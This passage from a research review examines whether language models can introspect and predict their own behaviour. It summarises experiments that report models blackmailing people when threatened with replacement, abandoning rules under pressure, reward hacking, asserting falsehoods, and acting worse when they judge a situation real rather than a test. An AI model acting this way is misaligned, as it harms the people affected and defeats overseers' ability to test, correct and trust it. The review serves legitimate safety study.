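Critics of the experiment argued that the fine-tuning merely teaches a model to ignore the hypothetical wording. Suppose a model is asked what the second character of its response would be if it had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". On the critics' reading, it treats this as "what is the second letter of the next country?", generates "Togo" internally and answers "o". M1 would then predict its own answers better than another model does because it tends to pick the same next country each time, without having learned anything about itself.

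Binder and colleagues reply that the forecast is more than a repetition, because the response is a country and the forecast is a letter from its name. The model has to work out the country and extract the letter without writing anything down, and the models did this poorly before training. GPT-4o also could not reliably learn which country M1 would name, even from thousands of examples. Binder and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is self-simulation, in which early layers of the network compute the response that the prompt would produce and later layers compute a property of it. The critics describe something similar, and the disagreement is largely about whether it counts as introspection. The conference version (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025), also called *Looking Inward*, uses the word only for privileged access to one's own behaviour.

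For forecasting, what the mechanism can predict matters more than its name. Self-simulation computes the response afresh instead of extrapolating from past ones, so it needs no record of past behaviour and could in principle work on an unfamiliar input. But the response has to be short enough for the network to compute before writing any of it, which would explain the failures on reviews and stories. An agent's conduct in an emergency may consist of dozens of commands, each depending on the result of the one before, and predicting that takes a more general kind of self-knowledge. A person who hates violent films, for example, can predict that they will pan one without composing the review in their head, but the models failed on this sort of question.

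### The problem of similar models

A model predicting its own behaviour may outscore an outsider only because the outsider, with a different design and different training data, is a poor stand-in for it. An outsider that resembled the model more closely might do just as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed their experiment in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* to address this problem.

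They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were near-twins, versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. Each item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured a model's underlying preference by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

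Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and computed a stated preference, Δmeta, from the probabilities of its possible answers. For every pair of models A and B, they calculated how closely A's stated preferences followed B's underlying preferences across the items. If A has privileged access, its stated preferences should follow its own underlying preferences more closely than those of a very similar model.

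A model's statements matched the probabilities of its near-twins, models almost identical to it, about as well as they matched its own, and the correlation with its own never exceeded 0.25. Similar models predicted one another better than dissimilar ones did, but once the researchers allowed for similarity, a model was no better at predicting itself. They found the same result when they asked which of two words better continued a text. It held even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where shared knowledge of the right answer couldn't explain why models agreed.

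Song and colleagues conclude that Binder's result might come from similarity, since those models differed in more than their fine-tuning. Their own experiment can't settle this, because they did no fine-tuning, and Binder's models also performed poorly before fine-tuning. In addition, "Is this sentence grammatical?" is a question about English, so an answer based on a model's knowledge of grammar is not a failed attempt to report its own probabilities. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a null result does not rule out success in other settings, such as with larger closed models.

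A more decisive test would combine the two designs by training a near-twin on M1's behaviour and using it as M2. If the twin predicted M1's behaviour as well as M1 does, any model with similar weights would have the same advantage. Another way to get a similar outsider is to ask the model itself what a typical AI agent would do, a control researchers have used in tests of how models behave under pressure.

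### When anyone else could find out just as easily

The same doubt arises in a simpler form in the case that Comșa and Shanahan accept as introspection, where a model correctly guesses its sampling temperature. They point out that one model could receive another's conversation history and carry on as if it were its own. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a useful definition of introspection has to exclude such cases. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

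Under their definition, an AI system introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can make mistakes, as long as an outsider using no more computation would make more.

Song and colleagues tested whether the temperature case meets this standard. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. They varied the actual temperature from 0 to 2, the subject (elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are video game creatures), and whether the sentence should be factual, crazy or neither. The models nearly always judged the temperature to be high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the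 actual setting. A second experiment used only sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and neither kind of judgement was better than guessing. The models Comșa and Shanahan had used were no longer available, and these were newer ones, but the results suggest that the earlier correct guesses depended on the style of the sentence.

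Running a model on an input takes a third party about as much effort as asking the model to forecast its response, and is much more reliable than Llama's forecasts, which were right 48.5 per cent of the time. Binder and colleagues concede this about their own tasks. Self-prediction can therefore be useful only where nobody can safely or faithfully stage the situation first. These situations are mostly the unusual conditions, which experiments on privileged access have hardly tested because each experiment needs a measured response to score the forecast against.

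### Describing a habit that nobody described

Binder and colleagues trained their models on questions about the models' own behaviour. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models only on the behaviour, without descriptions of it, and the models could still describe it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes how one of these models, fine-tuned to make risky choices, answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. Song and colleagues, in their study of grammar, describe how others of these models, fine-tuned to write insecure code, could state that their code was insecure.

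This is closer to what an operator needs than a prediction of the second letter of a country's name, because the description covers a whole class of decisions. The model also gives it without any training in self-prediction. Whether it counts as privileged access depends on what the outsider is allowed to see. Anyone who read the examples of risky choices would also conclude that they train a model to prefer risk, which is why Binder and colleagues exclude facts that follow from the training data. But the model can't look up those examples when it answers. It can use only the effect they had on its weights, and Lindsey takes the result to require access to the model's own internals. A company that bought the model and never saw its training data could learn something by asking it how it makes such decisions.

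Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on an association from their original training. Text on the internet presumably connects insecure code with discussions of insecure code, so fine-tuning a model on insecure code might also make it more likely to mention the topic. That explanation fits less well with a follow-up by Plunkett and colleagues, also described by Lindsey. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. The models could then report those weights with some accuracy without seeing their own choices. Ordinary text contains no association that would reveal randomly generated weights, although an outsider with the training examples could still estimate them.

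These results don't show whether a model's self-description stays accurate outside the situations that instilled the habit. "Risk-seeking" correctly describes how the model chooses between lotteries. It may or may not describe how the model would handle a full disk at one in the morning, and it doesn't specify how large a risk would make the model stop. A model could keep calling itself risk-seeking in situations where its choices had become cautious. To test this, researchers would need to collect the self-description first and then measure behaviour in settings far from the training examples.

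### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey also distinguishes predicting behaviour, which he calls self-modelling, from reporting internal states. He prefers to reserve "introspection" for access to the model's current state. In his reading of the dispute between Binder and Song, models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because a model has access to its own learned abstractions, but this does not show that they are aware of what is going on inside them.

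To test for introspection in this narrower sense, he planted the internal state himself. For example, he recorded a model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a pattern that represents bread. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

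At the most effective layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as successful only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output, as a model can infer its sampling temperature. The injected patterns did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. However, success depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

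In another experiment, Lindsey replaced a model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he planted the concept of bread in its activations from before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for saying it. Its judgement depended on its earlier internal state, but the reason it gave did not describe what had happened.

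A model could perform perfectly on these tests and still be bad at forecasting its own behaviour. The planted concept is present while the model answers, but a forecast is about a state the model would be in under different circumstances. At most, introspection might help an agent detect that its current state is abnormal and warn the operator.

How often a model gives such a warning depends partly on how its developer trained it to talk about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the injection experiment with open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. After post-training, false alarms disappeared, but Gemma detected only 10.8 per cent of injections at a moderate strength. When the researchers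 removed the pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having internal states. If so, a "no" from an ordinary assistant is weak evidence that nothing unusual is happening inside it.

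## Can a model predict what it would do under pressure?

The experiments on privileged access mostly covered small things, such as the second letter of a word. An operator is more likely to want to know whether an agent will follow its rules when a customer keeps pressuring it or a manager tells it to skip a check.

### A promise that never varies

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conflicts between policy and pressure in 12 regulated fields. A model first explained how it would handle such a conflict. In the same conversation, it then chose between several options, only some of which complied with the rules, and received a message challenging its choice. Some versions of the test added urgency, a manager's insistence or an argument that the rule did not really apply. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B graded the strength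 of the opening commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice complied.

Three open models completed 5,760 runs in total, and the commitment scored 4 or 5 in every run. In the standard set-up, GLM-5.3-Flash broke it in 6.2 per cent of runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5.5 per cent and Gemma 4 31B in 2.9 per cent. The commitment was still in the conversation when the models broke it.

An operator who treated these promises as forecasts would have been right at least 93.8 per cent of the time, but with a skill score of 0. Since the model makes the same promise before the runs in which it complies and before those in which it doesn't,

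P(breaks the rule | promised to comply) = P(breaks the rule),

and the promise carries no information about when the failures will come. For an agent that makes many decisions, even a low failure rate matters. If each of 50 decisions carried an independent 6.2 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one would be about 96 per cent. Breaches are more likely to cluster in certain situations, and a useful forecast would say which ones.

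The promises did not reflect changes in behaviour either. The standard set-up gave each model a persona that treated rules as non-negotiable, plus three invented memories of resisting pressure. When Kang and colleagues removed this text, Gemma's commitment still scored 4 or 5 every time, but its breach rate rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent. The other two models behaved much the same with or without it.

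Kang and colleagues suggest that a question about the particular scenario might draw out more varied answers, though they did not try one.

### Forecasts for particular situations

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar ask models to forecast their own behaviour in particular situations, using nine behavioural evaluations. Each evaluation measures how often a behaviour occurs under each of a set of conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, the conditions are exam subjects, and the model has to forecast, for every subject, the percentage of correct answers it will abandon after the user insists on a different one.

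The study has twelve model entries. Six are small or mid-sized models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7 Plus). The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice, once with a reasoning stage before it answers and once without.

The main score is the correlation between a model's forecasts f and its measured rates y across the conditions,

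r = Σ (f_i − f̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ (f_i − f̄)² × Σ (y_i − ȳ)²],

where f̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the rates and 0 if there is no such relation. A forecast that never varies, like the promises above, counts as 0. The correlation ignores the overall level, so a model that forecasts 5, 10 and 15 per cent when the true rates are 45, 50 and 55 still scores 1. Blandfort and Pawar measure errors in level separately.

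Measured rates contain noise, which limits how high any forecaster can score. A model that gives way on 20 per cent of questions in the long run will often show 10 or 30 per cent in a sample of 20. The researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect forecaster would reach. They simulate measuring the same rates twice, correlate the two sets and take the square root, so a correlation of 0.64 between the sets gives a ceiling of 0.8. They exclude any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71, because a low score there could be due to noise rather than poor forecasting.

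In the most important control, the researchers change only the subject of the question, from how often "you" would do something to how often "capable AI agents in general" would do it. If the answers about "you" contain real self-knowledge, they should predict the model's behaviour better than the general answers do. The table compares the two for forecasts made when the model could see the exact test questions. Its last column shows the average of the other models' measured rates, which serves as a prediction made without asking any model.

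| Evaluation | Behaviour measured | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general | Other models' measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Favouring or disfavouring an applicant by age, sex or race | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool as pressure mounts | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
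| Sycophancy | Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| τ² policy | Making a booking change that airline policy forbids | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| τ² transfer | Passing the airline customer to a person | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| MASK | Asserting something it does not believe | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
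| Agentic misalignment | Harming others when its goal or its own future is at risk | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Average | | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.53 |

When the model saw only a description of the situation, its forecasts of its own behaviour had an average correlation of +0.04 with its measured behaviour. The correlation rose to +0.19 when the model saw its own measured rates in other conditions, and to +0.24 when it saw the exact questions. A correlation of +0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between conditions.

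The extra information helps a model predict itself, but it helps other forecasters at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record of a model's past rates, reached +0.28, compared with +0.19 for the model itself. When models saw the exact questions, the average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at +0.35, compared with +0.24 for its own answers. Part of that lead may come from averaging, which cancels out quirks in individual answers. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this problem by scoring each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour. They conclude that a model describing itself is mostly describing AI assistants in general.

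### Where models behave alike and where they differ

If every model finds the same exam subjects hard, a model with perfect self-knowledge and a model that knows only what AI systems find hard will make the same forecasts. A tie between the two questions then says nothing about self-knowledge, because self-knowledge had no chance to make a difference. To see where it could have, the researchers estimate how much of a model's reliable variation is its own:

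model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. With r_pool at 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. This is an upper limit on what a self-model could add, since some of the variation may be nothing that a model could ever report.

The share is about 0.04 for Capability and 0.10 for reward hacking, so the null results there provide almost no evidence about self-knowledge. For τ² policy it is about 0.97. In this evaluation the model works as an airline's booking agent under a policy of some 1,300 words. Another model plays a customer who keeps insisting on a change that the policy forbids but the booking system allows. The models differ so much in when they give in that one model's behaviour can't be predicted from that of the others. Self-knowledge should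 therefore be easy to detect here, but the forecasts reached only +0.11.

That result is less decisive than it looks because it rests on seven conditions per model. The models also saw only the opening of each episode, which could run to 40 steps, so they may have failed because a long conversation is hard to foresee. DiscrimEval is a fairer test because its share is about 0.76, each decision takes a single response, and the model sees everything that will determine that decision. On DiscrimEval, the models' forecasts about themselves and about AI agents in general both scored +0.26.

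Models may still have a small amount of knowledge specific to themselves. After subtracting what other models' behaviour predicts, the forecasts made with the exact questions kept an average correlation of +0.12, mostly from DiscrimEval and sycophancy. A careful reading of the questions could produce the same correlation without any self-knowledge, so this is weak evidence either way.

### The flattering shift

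Models give different forecasts when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, forecasts for "you" were 15 percentage points lower when based on a description and 9 points lower when based on the exact questions. For exam performance, where a high rate is good, forecasts for "you" were higher. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the claims they fixed in advance.

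Epley and Dunning's students also flattered themselves, but unlike the models, they predicted other people's behaviour more accurately than their own. Across all nine evaluations, the models' forecasts from a description were on average 19 points below the measured rates when the question asked about "you" and 7 points below when it asked about AI agents in general. But the typical error, ignoring direction, was 25 points for the first question and 27 for the second. Asking about AI agents in general mostly replaced underestimates with a mix of overestimates and underestimates.

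One reason for the shift may be that models answer "Would you do this?" by stating a policy, but answer a question about AI agents by estimating a frequency. A follow-up with the six smaller models changed only the subject of the final question. When it asked about "you", 72 per cent of the answers were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent when it asked about a typical assistant. Describing the misconduct more clearly could make this worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite initially forecast that it would choose the wrong answer for points 75 per cent of the time, but its forecast fell to zero once the question stated that the test counted such choices.

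A model might also know its tendencies and conceal them. Survey researchers address this problem with list experiments, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them without saying which. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive item shows how common it is. When Blandfort and Pawar used this method on the six smaller models, the correlation with measured behaviour was 0.00. When they asked in slang and added a reassurance that models do this all the time, they got informative answers from Llama 4 Maverick on PropensityBench (about +0.47), but not from the other models they tried. Concealment therefore doesn't explain most of the failure, although they accept that they cannot fully separate it from ignorance.

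### Larger models and trained models

The larger, more capable models were barely better at forecasting their own behaviour from a description on the four evaluations where the study could compare them fairly. Their forecasts had a correlation with behaviour only 0.02 higher than the smaller models' forecasts, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. When the models had the exact questions, the average correlations were +0.36 for the larger models and +0.32 for the smaller ones. Reasoning before answering helped two of the three larger models, but it also improved their forecasts about AI agents in general, so the benefit seems to come from reading the questions better.

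Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour, to teach it how much more readily it endorses something when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". This tendency differs a lot between models. All four got better at predicting it, and Llama 3.3 70B's correlation rose from +0.46 to +0.93. But the training also changed the tendency, by an average of 27 points in Llama and 5 in Gemma 4 31B, so the records used as correct answers described the model as it was before training. An operator who trains a model this way has to measure its behaviour again afterwards.

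The gains did not generalise far. The researchers also repeated Binder and colleagues' training on properties of single responses. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but its forecasts of how often it would do something in the behavioural evaluations barely improved, from +0.18 to +0.19. The researchers hypothesise that training can teach the model to report a single response because that response forms within one pass through the network. A rate across hundreds of situations does not form this way, so they think training can only add it as a memorised fact.

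### When the threat is to the agent itself

The most extreme of the nine evaluations comes from tests Anthropic published in 2025. In simulated companies, 16 models from several developers handled email and could send messages without approval. A model might learn from the emails that the company would replace it that day, or that the company's plans conflicted with the goal in its instructions. The emails also gave it a way to prevent this by harming someone, and the researchers made the honest alternatives look hopeless.

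With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. A small addition to the prompt raised Maverick's rate to 12 per cent. Either pressure alone could lead to harmful acts, and no model committed them when both were absent. These models normally refuse harmful requests, so a forecast based on their usual behaviour would have put the rate of harmful acts at zero.

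In Blandfort and Pawar's version of the experiment, which used 24 variants of the scenarios, models could read the full instructions and every email before forecasting their own conduct. Their forecasts of misbehaviour were still almost always 0 per cent, while the measured rate reached 85 per cent in some variants. For the seven entries that misbehaved at all, the forecasts were too low by an average of 33 percentage points.

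Running the models in substitute scenarios predicted their behaviour much better than asking them did. Another model wrote new scenarios from a short description of each variant, and the researchers measured how often the tested model did harm in them. These rates had a correlation of +0.56 with behaviour in the original scenarios, against +0.18 for the models' own forecasts. The correlation dropped to +0.27 when the writer model could see the original prompts, because it copied the look of an email inbox but seldom recreated the choice that had led the tested model to misbehave. Substitute scenarios did poorly on most other evaluations, with an average correlation of +0.14 across the nine, so the method may work well only for scenarios with such a stark choice.

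Newer models differ by developer in how often they act harmfully in tests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the company's test. Blandfort and Pawar likewise recorded no harmful acts by Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 nano in 20 runs of each variant, but the DeepSeek, Gemini, Llama and Qwen models in their study committed some.

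For models that committed no harmful acts in testing, a forecast of "never" matches everything the testers have seen, but it is hard to know how far the forecast holds beyond that. Twenty runs of one variant without a harmful act are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent in that variant, and 480 such runs across all the variants are compatible with an average rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. It is hardest to know whether the forecast holds in situations unlike the test.

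Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in the longer post titled *Teaching Claude Why* that training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on that test but did not improve scores on a separate, broader audit of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had not trained on those scenarios. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A model that says "I would never do that" might therefore be right about the test but wrong about a deployment where the operator has renamed the assistant.

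### Behaviour in tests and behaviour that counts

A model may also behave differently because it believes it is being tested. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 2 per cent of runs when it believes it is in a test, and in 30 per cent when it believes the situation is real. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure

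0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

In deployment, where the model seldom suspects it is being tested, the rate would be close to 30 per cent. If the model predicted a rate of 4.8 per cent, it would score perfectly in the test but mislead the operator. A prediction that was right about deployment could score badly in the test.

A question such as "what would you do if the company were about to replace you?" sounds like part of a safety test, so the answer may describe how the model behaves in tests. An operator would need to know which situation the answer describes. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect whether a model recognised an evaluation, so some of the zeros they measured may be due to the model recognising the test. This matters less for their comparison of questions about "you" with questions about AI agents in general, because they score both against the same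 behaviour.

### Stated intentions that do predict behaviour

The case for self-reports is better when the questions are specific. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies often used personality questionnaires, which measure broad traits that predict particular acts poorly even in people. They instead used questions from the theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's intention to do a specific thing predicts whether they do it. An example is "I intend to flip cards carefully in this game", rather than a personality item such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious".

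One study tested 11 models on risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. For each model and task, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, random seed and system prompt, then checked whether the model's questionnaire answers and behaviour changed together. When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was +0.40 across the tasks other than implicit bias. That is within the range for people, whose intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47 in one large review. Answers to the personality questions correlated with behaviour at +0.07 at most on the same tasks.

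The relation was reversed for implicit bias. Models that expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias produced more stereotyped responses, whether or not they stated the intention and sorted the words in the same conversation.

An operator who asks a model to predict its behaviour usually sees that behaviour in a different conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the behavioural test in separate conversations, the correlation between answers and behaviour fell only from +0.67 to +0.53 for honesty, but from +0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two set-ups (+0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Answering questions about a policy tends to make a model follow it, so the same-conversation correlation evidently measured, in part, the effect of asking.

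When results are pooled over the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between stated intentions and later behaviour across conversations, both at about +0.65. Giving models personas made their self-reports steadier across conversations but did not produce a clearly positive correlation in any of the other nine. Even so, the two models are an exception to the near-zero results for self-report in *Strangers to Themselves*.

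Kocielnik and colleagues follow one model through different settings on the same task, whereas Blandfort and Pawar ask in which situations a model will do something more often. The first study also has no equivalent of the question about AI agents in general, so it can't show that the successful answers drew on information only that model had. The honesty result is still encouraging for an operator who only needs a usable forecast. It suggests asking about one specific behaviour, then checking in separate conversations whether the answers predict what the model in use does.

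### How the question changes the gap

Some of the gap between what models say and what they do comes from how researchers measure it. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models. Stated preferences came from abstract choices between pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Revealed preferences came from the models' choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas where those values conflict. The researchers ranked the values by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

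When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when they could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, because weak preferences no longer counted towards the ranking. When they could give those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Several declined to take a side in most dilemmas, which left too few choices for a stable ranking. The same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the researchers allow.

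The form of the question also mattered in Blandfort and Pawar's study. Given only a description, models scored +0.22 when they had to choose which of two situations they were more likely to act in, and +0.04 when they gave percentages. A low score on one kind of question therefore doesn't prove that a model has no usable self-model.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring models' choices into line with their stated values by putting each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This did not work reliably, and the Claude models became less consistent with their stated values. The improvement from allowing "depends" also has a drawback for forecasting, because it comes from excluding the comparisons on which the model has no firm preference. Those are likely to include the cases where a little pressure could determine the choice.

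## Can self-prediction be improved?

Developers have two ways to get better forecasts of a model's behaviour. They can train the model on records of its own behaviour, or they can run a copy of it in the situation and use what the copy does as the forecast, instead of asking the model. Training helps only if what the model learns carries over to new questions, and running a copy requires someone to be able to put it in the right situation.

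### Nine questions about one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues trained models to forecast simple properties of short responses. Zeng and colleagues use a broader set of nine question types, all of which a tester can check by running the model. In five, the model says whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, estimates how likely a change is, picks which of three edits is most likely to cause one, picks which part of the prompt would change the answer most if removed, or writes an edit that changes the answer. In the other four, it predicts its whole response, estimates its chance of being correct, recalls the confidence it stated in an earlier session that it can no longer see, or estimates how often a feature such as a particular function call appears in its responses.

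The prompts are maths problems, programming tasks, requests that may be harmful, and questions designed to reveal social bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill score of the 18 models, at 0.147 out of 1.

One of the maths problems shows how capable models mispredict their own answers. Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the model has to add their weights, which gives 125 + 498 = 623. The researchers added a note that "in this dataset" Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked separately whether the note would change their answers, both models said no, because they would rely on the relationship stated in the problem.

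Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction for much the same reason and was right, giving 622 in only three of ten runs. All three forecasts were equally plausible and described what a careful solver would do with a contradictory note. Nothing in them distinguished the model that behaved this way from the two that didn't.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about what influences its answers. A puzzle whose correct answer was one hour ended with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model predicted that removing this instruction would change its answer more than removing any other part. But it had ignored the instruction in all five runs, and removing it changed nothing. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five answers, mostly to 60, the number of minutes.

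### Training on answers checked by running the model

Zeng and colleagues generate training examples as follows:

1. A second language model takes a prompt from one of about 100 public datasets and proposes an edit, intended either to change the answer of the model in training or to leave it unchanged.
2. The model in training answers the original and edited prompts several times.
3. If the edit does not have the intended effect, the second model sees what happened and revises it. The researchers discard the example if no revision works.
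4. The observed result becomes the correct answer to a question about the edit. The same records also supply questions of the other types.

The second model often needs several attempts because it can't reliably predict where the first model's decision boundary is. For Llama 3.1 8B, the process produced 1,088 to 1,275 examples per question type. None came from the benchmark's four datasets.

The researchers then use reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they earn more reward than the model's other attempts at the same question. Each question gets 16 attempts. An attempt in the wrong format earns nothing, and any other attempt earns

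R = 0.5 + R_task.

For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, R_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a numerical forecast r of a measured rate g, it is 1 − (r − g)². For example, if an edit changes the answer in 30 per cent of runs and the model forecasts 50 per cent, R_task is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and the total reward is 1.46. A written edit scores higher the closer it stays to the original prompt, provided it changes the answer.

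This reward does little to train a model to predict its rare behaviour. If a model does something once in a thousand runs and forecasts "never", the error lowers its reward by one millionth of a point. A forecast of 3 per cent would lower it by less than a thousandth of a point.

Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour can change that behaviour, but the correct answers used in training describe the model as it was before. Zeng and colleagues therefore scored the trained models against new measurements of their behaviour, so any such change lowers their scores.

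### What the training achieved

The table shows each model's skill before and after training on all the question types together.

| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | −0.107 → −0.003 | −0.068 → −0.089 | +0.082 → −0.027 |
| How likely is the edit to change it? | −0.110 → −0.015 | −0.069 → −0.073 | −0.048 → −0.040 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | −0.058 → +0.112 | +0.073 → +0.111 | +0.055 → +0.074 |
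| Which part of the prompt matters most? | −0.026 → −0.018 | +0.030 → +0.041 | +0.032 → +0.102 |
| Write an edit that changes your answer | +0.492 → +0.591 | +0.572 → +0.642 | +0.570 → +0.661 |
| Predict your whole response | +0.174 → +0.236 | +0.489 → +0.447 | +0.341 → +0.483 |
| How likely are you to be correct? | −0.048 → +0.026 | −0.028 → −0.003 | +0.012 → −0.044 |
| How confident did you say you were? | −0.261 → −0.097 | −0.081 → −0.056 | −0.222 → −0.034 |
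| How often will this feature appear? | −0.116 → −0.006 | +0.050 → +0.056 | −0.103 → −0.037 |
| Average | −0.007 → +0.092 | +0.108 → +0.120 | +0.080 → +0.127 |

The average rose in all three models, but almost all of the skill they ended up with came from two questions, writing an edit and predicting the whole response. Averaged over the other seven questions, training raised the models from below the dummy predictor to about its level, with every trained model within 0.002 of zero. After training, none of the three beat the dummy predictor on whether an edit will change the answer, the question from the Grace and Alex example, and GPT-OSS-20B lost the skill it had started with.

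The high scores for writing an edit are little evidence of self-knowledge. The dummy predictor scores zero on this question, so every successful edit counts as skill, even if it was easy to find. For example, when asked to edit a question about a society's first annual exhibition so that its own answer would change, GPT-OSS-20B replaced "first" with "second", which would change almost anyone's answer.

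Some of the improvement also came from learning to give a usable answer. Untrained models sometimes reasoned until they ran out of space and never answered, which counted as a failure. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better answers, rather than a larger number of usable ones, accounted for 88 per cent of the rise in raw scores for Qwen3-8B, 45 per cent for Llama and 38 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen's overall improvement was the smallest of the three, however. On a test of general ability, Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B each lost about five percentage points after the training, while Llama gained nearly three.

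Training on a single question type had uneven effects on the others. Training Llama only on which part of a prompt matters most barely changed its skill at that question, but raised its skill at choosing between three edits from −0.058 to +0.148. Training it directly on the choice between edits raised that skill only to +0.068. Training Qwen only on recalling its confidence lowered its skill at predicting features of its responses from +0.050 to −0.150. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model on one kind of self-prediction will improve, or even preserve, its skill at another.

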